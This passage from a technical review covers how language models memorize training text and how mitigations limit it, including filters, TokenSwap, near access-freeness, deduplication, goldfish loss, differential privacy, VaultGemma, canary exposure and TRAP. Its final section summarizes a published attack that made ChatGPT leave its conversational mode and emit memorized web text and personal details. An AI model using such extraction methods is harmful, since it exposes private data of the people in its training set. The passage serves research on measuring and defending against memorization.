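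GitHub has since changed how it handles matches more than how it detects them. GitHub (2023) announced a test version of "code referencing", which lists the repositories where matching code appears and the licences that cover it. GitHub explains that users can now either block matching suggestions or allow them and receive a notice of the source. The notice is more useful than a blocked suggestion to a programmer willing to credit the author or follow the licence.

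GitHub still compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of the public repositories on GitHub.com. According to the documentation in mid-2026, it does not search private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. For suggestions that appear as the programmer types, referencing applies only to those the programmer accepts unchanged. GitHub says that less than one percent of suggestions match public code.

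That percentage counts only the matches the comparison finds, so it is not a memorization rate. It leaves out restyled copies that escape the comparison, and it may include routine code that any programmer would write the same way. No published test appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment on the current filter, so it is unknown whether restyled copies still get through. An evaluator could test this by normalizing names and layout before scoring outputs for similarity.

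Ippolito and colleagues still regard filters against verbatim copying as necessary but insufficient, and exact tests as an efficient way to find obvious and undeniable memorization. A long exact match is good evidence because there is no threshold to debate.

### Changing the common words: TokenSwap

MemFree intervenes only when an output is about to repeat a stored string. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs* (Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi, 2025) introduced TokenSwap, which intervenes throughout generation and needs no access to the training data. TokenSwap relies on the finding that small models memorize far less than large ones but are nearly as good at choosing words like "the" and "in".

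The rule runs a second, much smaller model alongside the main one. A fixed list *G* contains 110 common grammatical words, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs. For each next token *v*, the final probability is

*p*<sub>final</sub>(*v*) = *p*<sub>main</sub>(*v*) if *v* is not in *G*

*p*<sub>final</sub>(*v*) = *α* × *p*<sub>small</sub>(*v*) if *v* is in *G*

The factor *α* is the total probability that the main model gives to the words in *G*, divided by the total that the small model gives them. Scaling by *α* keeps the main model's total probability for grammatical words, and the small model's probabilities determine how that total is split among them.

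Suppose a memorized passage continues with "of". The main model gives "of" a probability of 0.95 and all other words on the list 0.02. The small model has not memorized the passage and gives "in" 0.30, "of" 0.20, "for" 0.10 and the rest of the list nothing.

| Word | Main model | Small model | TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | under 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.485 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.323 |
| for | under 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.162 |

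Here *α* is 0.97 / 0.60, or about 1.62. Greedy decoding now writes "in" and departs from the passage. Under sampling, the right word is about a third as likely as before. Words from the list made up 23 percent of the tokens in a sample of web text, so a 50-token passage contains about twelve. If each lost two thirds of its probability, the exact passage would become roughly half a million times less likely. Prashant and colleagues prove more generally that the chance of reproducing a passage shrinks exponentially with its length. The proof assumes that the small model has memorized very little and that the disruptions at different words are independent. The first assumption could fail for a widely copied licence.

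The main test on an existing model used Pythia 6.9B, with DistilGPT-2 as the small model, and 184 prose passages that Pythia was known to have memorized. ROUGE-L measures the similarity of two texts on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words or characters they share in the same order, allowing gaps.

| | Normal decoding | TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact completions | 65.2% | 6.0% |
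| Average ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Edits needed, as a share of text length | 0.18 | 0.56 |

All three measures improve substantially, including the two that tolerate differences, so TokenSwap does more than make small changes to the copied text. However, the test used only greedy decoding, and because TokenSwap works by lowering probabilities, a test should measure them. The sample is also small and contains only natural-language text.

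The loss in quality was modest. For Llama 3 8B, average prediction error on general text rose from 2.38 to 2.52, and scores on multiple-choice tests of common sense barely changed. These tests depend little on a model's choice of prepositions, so they don't measure how much worse long pieces of writing become.

The choice of words to swap also determines what TokenSwap can protect. It is a plausible defense against reciting prose, which is full of words like "of" and "the", but a poor one against disclosing private facts such as a patient's phone number, which contains no grammatical words. If the prompt already contains everything up to the number, the main model's probabilities for the digits are unchanged, and a memorized number comes out as easily as before. Source code has the same problem to a lesser degree, and Prashant and colleagues suggest that it may need a different word list.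 They also warn that the method does not address privacy attacks that try to establish whether a text was in the training data.

### Bounding outputs by a model without the work

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines near access-freeness, which requires a model's outputs to stay close to those of a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work. MemFree and TokenSwap do not use this comparison. Counterfactual memorization uses a similar one to measure average performance on a text, while near access-freeness limits the probability of every possible output.

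Let *C* be a copyrighted work, safe<sub>*C*</sub> a model trained without access to it, and *x* a prompt. In the strictest version, a model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every work *C*, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × safe<sub>*C*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

Adding up over all outputs that are substantially similar to *C* gives the guarantee that matters:

Pr(*p* copies *C* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × Pr(safe<sub>*C*</sub> copies *C* | *x*)

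If the safe model would produce a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ and *k* is 10 bits, the real model can produce it with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁸. At *k* = 70 the bound exceeds one, so it guarantees nothing. The size of *k* therefore matters as much as the fact that a model satisfies the definition for some *k*.

The sum covers near-copies as well as exact ones, so trivial rewording does not get around the guarantee, though it does get around MemFree. If the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will copy it too, so the definition allows this. The definition does not limit what the weights contain. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could encode its whole training set in its weights and still comply, provided its outputs stay within the bound.

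They also show how to build such a model from any training method. The procedure divides the training data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half, *q*₁ and *q*₂. For each output, it takes the smaller of the two probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The safe model for each work is the one trained on the half that doesn't contain it.

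Suppose each half contains one memorized poem, which its model recites half of the time. In all other respects the two models are identical.

| Output | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Smaller of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem in the first half | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem in the second half | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both models recite poems, but their combination never does. Every other text is twice as probable as it was under either model, so *k* is 1 bit. In general, *k* is at most −log₂(1 − *d*), where *d* is the total variation distance between the two models' output distributions for the prompt. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

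Comparing the models over all possible passages is impractical for long texts, so Vyas and colleagues offer a simpler version based on rejection. A model trained on all the data generates an output, and the program accepts it only if it is at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> times as probable under that model as under each of the safe models. Otherwise the program samples again. Retrying weakens the guarantee. If the program accepts a share *ν* of attempts, the bound rises from *k* to *k* + log₂(1/*ν*), so accepting half of them adds one bit and accepting one in a thousand adds about ten.

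### Objections to near access-freeness

The construction depends on keeping each work in one half of the data. If both halves contain a novel, or one contains the novel and the other a long excerpt, both models may reproduce the shared text, and taking the smaller probability no longer suppresses it. Prashant and colleagues saw this with CP-Fuse, a related method that blends two models trained on separate data. They overtrained models on a set of short stories until an unprotected model completed 83 percent of them exactly. CP-Fuse reduced this to zero when the training sets were fully separate, but the rate was 49 percent when they partly overlapped. Web data overlap widely, so the second result is closer to what a developer should expect.

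*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that the construction can fail even when the data are properly separated. A training method could build a lookup table from the ideas of each work to its full text. If only one half of the data contains a story, and a user describes its plot without quoting it, the model trained on that half outputs the story with probability one. The model trained on the other half gives that exact text some tiny probability, say 10⁻³⁰⁰. For every other text, the smaller of the two probabilities is zero, because the first model would never output it. Rescaling therefore raises the story's probability from 10⁻³⁰⁰ to one.

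The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds because their *k* depends on the prompt. Here *k* is about 1,000 bits, which is too large to guarantee anything. No one trains language models as lookup tables, so the result proves that the definition permits this failure but not that the failure is common. An evaluator can check for this failure by computing *k* for the prompts in the audit, especially those that describe protected works.

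A small *k* that holds for all prompts has a different weakness because it limits each answer separately. Cohen constructs a model whose answers look like coin flips. Each prompt asks about one bit of the training data, and the model is very slightly more likely to give the correct value. With *k* = 0.1, the correct bit comes up about 53.6 percent of the time instead of 50. A user who asks 10,000 times and takes the majority will almost certainly get the bit right, and can reconstruct the entire dataset by doing this for every bit, even though no single answer departs noticeably from the safe model's. Like the result of a greedy test that examines one output, the guarantee is weaker when someone can make many attempts.

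Both concerns have some experimental support. Cohen reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a variant of the rejection method. When they used the caption of a training image as the prompt, 0.40 percent of single attempts gave an infringing result. Trying repeatedly and keeping the closest image raised this to 13.64 percent, and optimized prompts raised it to 77.36 percent. The variant fixed the share of accepted outputs instead of *k*, so the published theorem does not apply to it directly. Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of a weakness, but accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

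Other critics question whether a model without access is the right comparison. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue that this comparison is too strict because it suppresses influences that copyright permits, such as facts, ideas, parody, and works whose copyright has expired. They argue that it is also too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. For example, Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce what was original in the photograph without having trained on the photograph itself, so removing the photograph alone does not produce a safe model.

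Relaxing the definition of "safe" is difficult. A developer who wants to allow parodies of a song might let the song's safe model learn from it, but the final model must also stay close to the safe models for all other works. If any of those models has learned nothing from the song and gives the parody almost no probability, the bound still suppresses the parody. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that every safe model would need to treat the song similarly, which defeats much of the purpose of having separate models.

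Cohen accepts both criticisms but considers leniency the more serious problem. A mathematical guarantee against copying that is too strict only makes the model less useful, whereas one that is too lenient fails to prevent copying. Cohen therefore proposes a different guarantee, which covers a user's whole interaction with a model instead of a single answer. It compares the real model with one trained without the work or anything derived from it. If a user would copy with probability at most *β* when using the second model, the probability of copying with the real one must be at most *κ*.

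This excludes the lookup table. It also excludes leaks of one bit at a time, because it counts all of a user's prompts together. But nobody can verify *β* for a real person. The known way to achieve the guarantee is also demanding, since it requires training with differential privacy on data in which no work's protected expression appears in more than one item. Cohen thinks such a dataset is feasible at tens of thousands of items, which is enough to adapt an existing model, but hopeless at the scale of pretraining.

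## Deduplication, altered training losses and differential privacy

A filter leaves memorized text in the weights, but a developer who has not yet trained the model can try to keep the text out of them. The main ways are to remove repeated text from the training data, change the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces), and limit how much any one example can change the weights.

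### Removing repeated text

Deduplication changes only the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tested two forms of it on C4, a public collection of web text, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. One form removed near-duplicate documents, and the other deleted any 50-token string that occurred more than once. Both reduced memorization without making the models worse at predicting text.

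*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* later tested whether the same models still memorized passages that had been frequent in the original C4. It confirmed the overall reduction but described any deduplication of hundreds of gigabytes as necessarily imperfect, since one reasonable definition of a duplicate misses copies that another would catch.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, showed why removing copies helps so much. On average, models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. The attacks in the paper generate text and then try to pick out the memorized sequences, so the relevant definition is extractable memorization. The known methods for picking them out did hardly better than chance on sequences that occurred only once.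 Models trained on deduplicated data were considerably harder to attack in this way.

Deduplication protects the remaining copy less well against other tests. An evaluator who holds the training data already knows the true suffix, so they don't have to recognize it among other outputs. The copy's counterfactual memorization may even rise.

Text that repeats with small changes is a larger problem. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, inserted artificial sequences of about 100 tokens into a model's training data, some as exact copies and others with a few tokens replaced. They measured memorization by membership inference, trying to tell from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers often evaluate such tests by the AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen one,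 which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

| Versions of the sequence in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, each with about a third of the tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, each with four tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Replacing four tokens per copy barely changed what the model retained. Even with a third of the tokens replaced, ten altered copies increased retention more than one exact copy did.

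A program that deletes repeated 50-token strings would catch the exact copies but could miss the altered ones. If every 25th token of a 100-token sequence changes, no unaltered run is longer than 24 tokens. Shilov and colleagues spread the replacements evenly to make the copies harder to remove, and still found significant memorization. An AUC of 0.87 means that a developer who removes all exact repeats may leave much of the cause of memorization in place, though it does not mean that the model would recite the sequence.

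### Leaving tokens out of the loss

In ordinary training, a program scores the model's prediction of every token in a passage and adjusts the weights to improve all of them. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave some tokens out of the score. Their goldfish loss is

loss = −(1 / |*G*|) × Σ *G*<sub>*i*</sub> log P(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | all earlier tokens)

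Here *G*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The loss omits about one token in *k*. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them.

When the model later generates the passage, it must predict each omitted token from what it has learned about language in general, and one wrong prediction makes the output diverge from the passage. Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives memorized tokens a probability of 0.999 and omitted ones 0.95. After ordinary training, it would reproduce a 256-token passage in full 77 percent of the time. With every third token omitted, that falls to 0.999¹⁷¹ × 0.95⁸⁵, or about 1 percent. For a 16-token passage, it falls only from 98 to 75 percent.

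The training loss must omit the same tokens every time the passage occurs, because if the choice were random on each pass, the model would eventually train on all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns the *h* tokens before each position into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. If that number is below 1/*k*, the loss omits the next token. It then omits the same words of a news story on every website that carries it, regardless of the surrounding text.

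If the context *h* is too short, the model will fail to learn common phrases. With *h* = 7, it might never learn that "Power" ends "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". The researchers chose 13 tokens.

Goldfish loss is designed to prevent discoverable memorization with an exact match. In a test designed to force memorization, Llama 2 7B was trained 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with goldfish loss at *k* = 4. The model trained with goldfish loss still produced matching subsequences about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles, so a test for approximate memorization would detect some retention.

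Hans and colleagues also tested more normal conditions, training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. At *k* = 4, its similarity scores on those passages mostly overlapped with those of a model that had not trained on them. All 2,000 outputs diverged from the original passages, 81 percent of them at an omitted token, which supports the explanation of how the method works.

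Beam search is a harder test because it can get past a single improbable token, but it also typically failed to recover the passages. Membership inference still worked, with only slightly lower accuracy than on an ordinary model. At *k* = 4 the model trains on three quarters of the tokens in a passage, which is enough to make the passage more predictable than unseen text. A counterfactual test would probably detect this too.

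The model's benchmark scores were not systematically lower, but it learned more slowly per token read. It reached a prediction error similar to that of standard training after the same number of tokens had counted toward the loss, which at *k* = 4 means reading about a third more text.

Goldfish loss can't remove what a model has already memorized. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used it while training existing 70- and 405-billion-parameter models further on Wikipedia, with half the tokens omitted from the loss. Exact matches fell to about the level of control text. The 405-billion-parameter model still showed a small increase, probably because it had memorized some of the omitted tokens in pretraining.

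Goldfish loss is also less effective for short secrets, as the 16-token example suggests. If the mask omits a quarter of all tokens at random, it has a 32 percent chance of omitting none of the tokens in a four-token secret. In the experiment with invented drug names, Zhao and colleagues found that goldfish loss at *k* = 4 preserved the models' medical capabilities well but protected the names poorly. Extra copies of a record did less additional harm than under ordinary training, as expected when every copy omits the same tokens.

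### Near-duplicates in Apertus

The largest published test of goldfish loss is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing center. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team omitted only 2 percent of tokens from the loss, choosing which to omit by hashing the 50 tokens before each one.

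To measure the effect, they inserted passages from old Project Gutenberg books into the training data between one and 128 times. They then prompted the trained models with 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 generated tokens with the original. The average ROUGE-L score was about 0.18 for both models, the same as for passages they had not inserted, and it hardly rose with the number of copies.

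A low score can also come from bad output. Under greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter model often fell into loops, and looping text scores low whether or not the model has memorized the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test with sampling, which produced text with nearly as varied a vocabulary as the real books. ROUGE-L stayed at 0.18 even for passages with 128 copies, and the longest unbroken copied stretch averaged about 1 percent of the suffix. This is good evidence that looping does not explain the low scores.

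Training a second Apertus with the ordinary loss would show how much of the result is due to goldfish loss. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) made that comparison with smaller training runs. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages it had seen 128 times, while models trained with goldfish loss, with 2 percent of tokens omitted, stayed below 0.4.

At an omission rate of 2 percent, a 500-token suffix has ten tokens omitted on average, but a 50-token suffix has a 36 percent chance of having none omitted. Success with long suffixes therefore doesn't guarantee the same rate with short ones, so an evaluator should also run the standard 50-token test on a model trained this way.

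The method failed on text that exists in many slightly different versions, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the hashing "fragile to near-duplicates". Of 10,672 inserted passages, 22 had a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The training set's web data also contained these works, with different line breaks and spacing.

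One extra line break changes the hash for every position whose 50-token context includes it. The inserted passages had a line break about every 21 tokens, so a web copy with different line breaks would share almost no 50-token contexts with them. The two versions then omit different tokens, and the model can learn from one what the other omits. Each version omits one token in 50, so both omit the same token only about once in 2,500. A shorter hashing context would make the two masks agree again sooner after each difference, but it would also block more common phrases. Normalizing spaces and line breaks before hashing, which Hans and colleagues recommend, would help with formatting but not with changed words.

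Goldfish loss fails on near-copies for much the same reason that deduplication does, since both depend on recognizing a repeated string. Works that many websites quote from different editions are the most likely to get past both methods.

### What differential privacy guarantees for one record

Differential privacy does not depend on recognizing any text. It limits how much the presence of one record can change the result of training. A training procedure *A* satisfies it with parameters *ε* and *δ* if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible results,

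Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *O*] ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*A*(*D*′) is in *O*] + *δ*

When *δ* is zero, this is called pure differential privacy. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection.

The usual way to train a language model under this guarantee is DP-SGD. At each step, the program works out how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. A calculation over all the steps then gives *ε* and *δ*.

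The guarantee holds for anything that someone later does with the model, including prompting it. Suppose one record contains a secret number, and a model trained without that record would produce it in response to some prompt with probability one in a million. Let *O* be the event that the model produces the number. Under pure differential privacy with *ε* = 8, the model trained with the record produces it with probability at most

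e⁸ × 0.000001 ≈ 2,981 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.003

The risk may have grown almost 3,000-fold, but it is still small. If an attacker can try 1,000 different numbers, however, the chance of success without the record is already one in a thousand, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The choice of *ε* therefore has to account for the number of guesses an attacker can make.

These probabilities average over the randomness in both training and output. Like counterfactual memorization, differential privacy describes a training procedure rather than one set of weights. A particular model could give the number a higher probability than 0.003, but the chance that training yields a model that produces the number more than half the time is at most 0.6 percent.

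Copies weaken the guarantee quickly. A dataset with ten records containing the number differs from one with none in ten steps, and each step multiplies the bound by e<sup>*ε*</sup>. With *ε* = 1 and ten copies, the limit is

e¹⁰ × 0.000001 ≈ 22,026 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.022

With *ε* = 8, the same ten copies would multiply the original probability by e⁸⁰, which is no limit at all.

Interpreting a stated *ε* requires knowing the unit of protection, meaning what the developer counted as one record. If each email is a record and fifty emails mention the same diagnosis, the guarantee limits what the model learns from any one email, but the model may still learn the diagnosis from all fifty. Counting all of one person's emails as a single record would cover repetition within those emails, but not the same diagnosis in other people's emails.

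### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start. It reports a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one, so a novel spans many sequences.

Google also used some documents more than once (fewer than three times for most sources, but up to seven), and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. The table applies the bound to a secret that a model would otherwise produce once in a million attempts. *δ* contributes too little to affect the rounded figures.

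| Sequences containing the secret | Highest probability allowed at *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000007 |
| 2 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 0.0004 |
| 7 | No limit |

Copies on different websites add to these repetitions. The formal guarantee is strong for a secret in a single sequence, but it could in principle disappear entirely for a document that Google sampled seven times.

The bound is a worst case, and the measured results were much better. Sinha and colleagues tested about a million training passages with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and found no exact copies and none within a 10 percent edit distance. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had a detectable rate of memorization. Finding none in a million random passages would put the true rate below about three in a million, although that figure covers only exact and near-exact completions from true prefixes.

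Training with differential privacy substantially reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table compares the model with a Gemma model of the same size and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

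Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found a gap in longer answers. On AI topics, 43.2 percent of VaultGemma's factual claims held up, compared with 51.9 percent of Gemma 3 1B's. On science topics, the figures were 39.5 and 50.4 percent.

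Some of this loss may be hard to avoid. The training procedure treats a fact that appears in only one or two documents the same way whether it is a private address or the date of a minor battle, so the noise that hides the address also hides the date.

VaultGemma's guarantee also covers only its pretraining data. If a company trains the model further on its own records, those records have no protection unless that training also uses differential privacy. The company's customers could easily assume that the original model's "private" label covers those records too.

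### Planted secrets and the exposure score

Testing whether training protects a secret is easier if the evaluator chose the secret. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced the method, which inserts artificial secrets, called canaries, into the training data. Its researchers also used it to test Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The evaluator picks a format, such as a four-digit code, plants a random code in a training record, and trains the model. She then has the model score every possible code in the same context and ranks them from most to least probable. The exposure of the planted code is

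exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A planted code that ranks first among 10,000 possible codes has an exposure of 13.3 bits. Its exposure is 6.6 bits at rank 100 and 1 bit at rank 5,000. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying codes in the model's order.

Because the code is random, a model that was not trained on it is no more likely to rank it first than any other candidate. Exposure therefore includes a baseline similar to the one in counterfactual memorization, but requires only one training run. A code can rank first among the candidates and still be so improbable that the model never generates it, so exposure does not measure extraction.

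Exposure also depends heavily on how the evaluator plants the secrets. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails that ended with a four-digit code. When the draft contained the code, the models learned to copy it and hardly memorized it, even after many repetitions. When the draft hid the code but the rewritten email included it, the models had to recall it, and memorization could become strong after a few repetitions.

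A planted secret's exposure also depends on the other secrets in the training data. In Qwen3-1.7B, codes that appeared twice had an exposure well above chance if the data also contained codes that appeared up to 64 times, but their exposure fell to chance when every planted code appeared only twice. Codes placed late in training were also easier to detect than earlier ones with more copies. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low risk under one test design is not enough evidence of low risk under another. An evaluator comparing two mitigations should at least keep the secrets, their number and their positions the same.

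Even in a test with identical secrets, an effect attributed to differential privacy can have another cause. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) studied small models for computer security incident response teams, whose vulnerability scans contain internal addresses and machine names that an attacker could use. The researchers added 20 artificial identifiers, with ten copies of each, to 3,000 synthetic records and ranked each identifier among 100 similar alternatives.

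They compared ordinary training with a version that processes 32 records per update instead of four and stores the original weights at lower precision. They then added DP-SGD to the second version, since DP-SGD usually runs with large batches like these. The table gives the average exposure in bits.

| Training method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
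| Ordinary | 3.49 | 4.48 | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| Larger batches, no privacy guarantee | 1.38 | 2.83 | 3.20 | 1.24 |
| DP-SGD, *ε* = 8 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 2.68 | 1.26 |
| DP-SGD, *ε* = 2 | 1.50 | 2.51 | 2.92 | 1.45 |

Nearly all of the reduction in memorization occurred without differential privacy. Adding DP-SGD, or tightening its privacy budget from 8 to 2, made no statistically significant difference. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly suggest that differential privacy had greatly reduced memorization.

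Larger batches mean fewer updates to the weights, about 300 instead of 2,400. When Kapelinski and Kreutz stopped ordinary training after 300 updates, they reproduced 66 to 132 percent of the reduction, with an average of 100 percent. Random ranking among 101 candidates would give an average exposure of about 1.4 bits, so Gemma and VaultGemma were already at chance and had no room to improve. The VaultGemma column also confirms that private pretraining does not protect data used in later training, since VaultGemma leaked about as much as Gemma under ordinary training.

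The formal guarantee still has value, because testing 20 secrets with four attacks can't rule out leaks that a better attack would find. But it provides almost no assurance about these particular secrets. If it protects one record at a time, the bound for ten copies at *ε* = 2 is a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The study also can't show how much protection would degrade a working model, because none of its models learned to classify vulnerability severity well enough to be useful.

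The number of updates may also affect the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. In their experiments, DP-SGD at *ε* = 8 protected the invented drug names well, even those with 64 copies, but reduced medical capability. They used batches of about 512 records for DP-SGD and four for the other methods, so two passes through 7,340 records took roughly 29 updates with DP-SGD and 3,670 with the others. A control with the same number of updates and no added noise would show how much of the protection, and of the lost capability, came from differential privacy itself.

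Kapelinski and Kreutz also tried replacing identifiers with coded labels before training. This lowered the exposure of the original identifiers by 40 to 61 percent under ordinary training, and the models showed no sign of memorizing the labels instead. The approach works only for secrets that a program can recognize. In the medical records, a filter for personal details removed names and addresses but left the invented drugs, and the models memorized those almost as readily as before.

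### Penalizing what a second model can't predict

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, propose a loss that does not require the developer to identify the secrets. They split the training records at random into two halves and train a reference model on one half in the ordinary way. The main model trains on the other half, with a penalty on each token that it predicts much better than the reference model does. For a token *x*, the loss is

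−log *p*<sub>main</sub>(*x*) + *w* × max(0, log *p*<sub>main</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) − *τ*)

The threshold *τ* sets how far the main model's log-probability for a token can exceed the reference model's before the penalty applies, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the main model gives "Street" a probability of 0.90 in an address and the reference model gives it 0.85. The logarithms differ by only 0.06, because both models learned the pattern from many addresses. If the main model gives a digit of someone's phone number 0.80 and the reference model gives it 0.10, the difference is 2.08. When the difference exceeds *τ*, a penalty with *w* = 1 cancels the push to learn the token, and a larger *w* pushes the main model to lower the token's probability.

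TRAP's target definition is close to counterfactual memorization, but TRAP needs one extra model instead of hundreds. If every token in a secret of *L* tokens stays within the threshold *τ*, the main model's probability for the whole secret is at most e<sup>*Lτ*</sup> times the reference model's. Near access-freeness sets a similar limit on outputs. TRAP offers no formal guarantee because it only discourages the model from exceeding the threshold.

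Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested mitigations on student essays with real personal details, synthetic job applications, and medical cases with an artificial patient number. They used four scores, including exposure and the difference from the reference model, and judged each mitigation by whichever score showed the most memorization. TRAP removed most of the measurable memorization with little increase in prediction error. Most other altered losses, including goldfish, hardly reduced it. Differential privacy reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only when the model also lost most of what it had learned in training.

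Using four scores makes this stronger evidence than a test of exact copying would be. TRAP trains against one of these scores, which could favor it, but its advantage held under each score separately.

The same study shows that overall prediction error is a poor measure of the risk to individuals. In one experiment, the correct answer in 1 percent of the training records was a random four-digit number that did not appear in the prompt. The model memorized these 20 numbers almost perfectly while its error on unseen records still looked good. Stopping training when that error reached its minimum, as developers often do, reduced memorization considerably. But in this mixture, the easy records kept improving the average for several more passes, during which the model could only memorize the rare ones. TRAP brought memorization of even these numbers close to the untrained level.

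An attacker who trains their own comparison models might find more than the four scores did, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues have not tested. The released model also learns from only half the data, although it still outperformed rival methods that used all of it. Duplicates are also a problem, because the method assumes each secret is in only one half. If both halves contain the same phone number, both models can memorize it, the difference between them disappears, and the penalty no longer applies. A developer would have to keep all copies and near-copies of a record in the same half, which again requires finding them.

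## Alignment, unlearning and editing of trained models

Developers rarely want to retrain a finished model from scratch, so many mitigations adjust the existing model. Alignment is further training on conversations and human ratings, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that declines some requests. Unlearning is further training intended to make the model forget chosen texts. Editing changes selected weights directly. Steering alters the model's internal calculations while it generates text, without changing the weights.

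All four can lower the chance of a copy under the prompts the developer uses for tuning or testing. A small change can be enough, because a complete copy requires every token to be right. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.99, and an edit cuts the tenth token's probability to 0.001 without affecting the others. The chance of a full copy drops from 61 percent to about 0.06 percent. But someone who includes the first ten tokens in the prompt still gets the remaining 40 about two times in three. Real methods usually change the probabilities of more than one token, but we still can't conclude from a low score on one prompt that another prompt would fail to extract the text.

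### ChatGPT before and after a change of prompt

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tried to extract training text from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Their attack on open models supplies a snippet of web text for the model to continue. But a chat service turns every prompt into a user's message, so the model answers the text instead of continuing it. When the researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo to continue a sentence about how many people the BBC employs, it replied that the sentence lacked the necessary information, although they later showed that it had memorized the passage.

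They adapted the attack by asking the model to repeat a few random tokens and then continue. In 50 million tokens of output, only 0.02 percent were part of a 50-token copy of text from the web. The smallest OPT model they tested, though much less capable, had a higher rate of 0.031 percent, so alignment seemed to have worked by this test.

The researchers then found a kind of input that makes the model stop writing conversationally and produce text like a model that has only been pretrained. The output was often nonsense, but the rate of copied text was about 150 times as high as before. With $200 of queries, they obtained over 10,000 different passages that matched a nine-terabyte collection of public web text, the longest with more than 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9 percent contained personal details that appeared in the collection.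 These counts are too low, since a manual web search found 150 copies in a sample of 494 outputs, while the automatic comparison had found 70.

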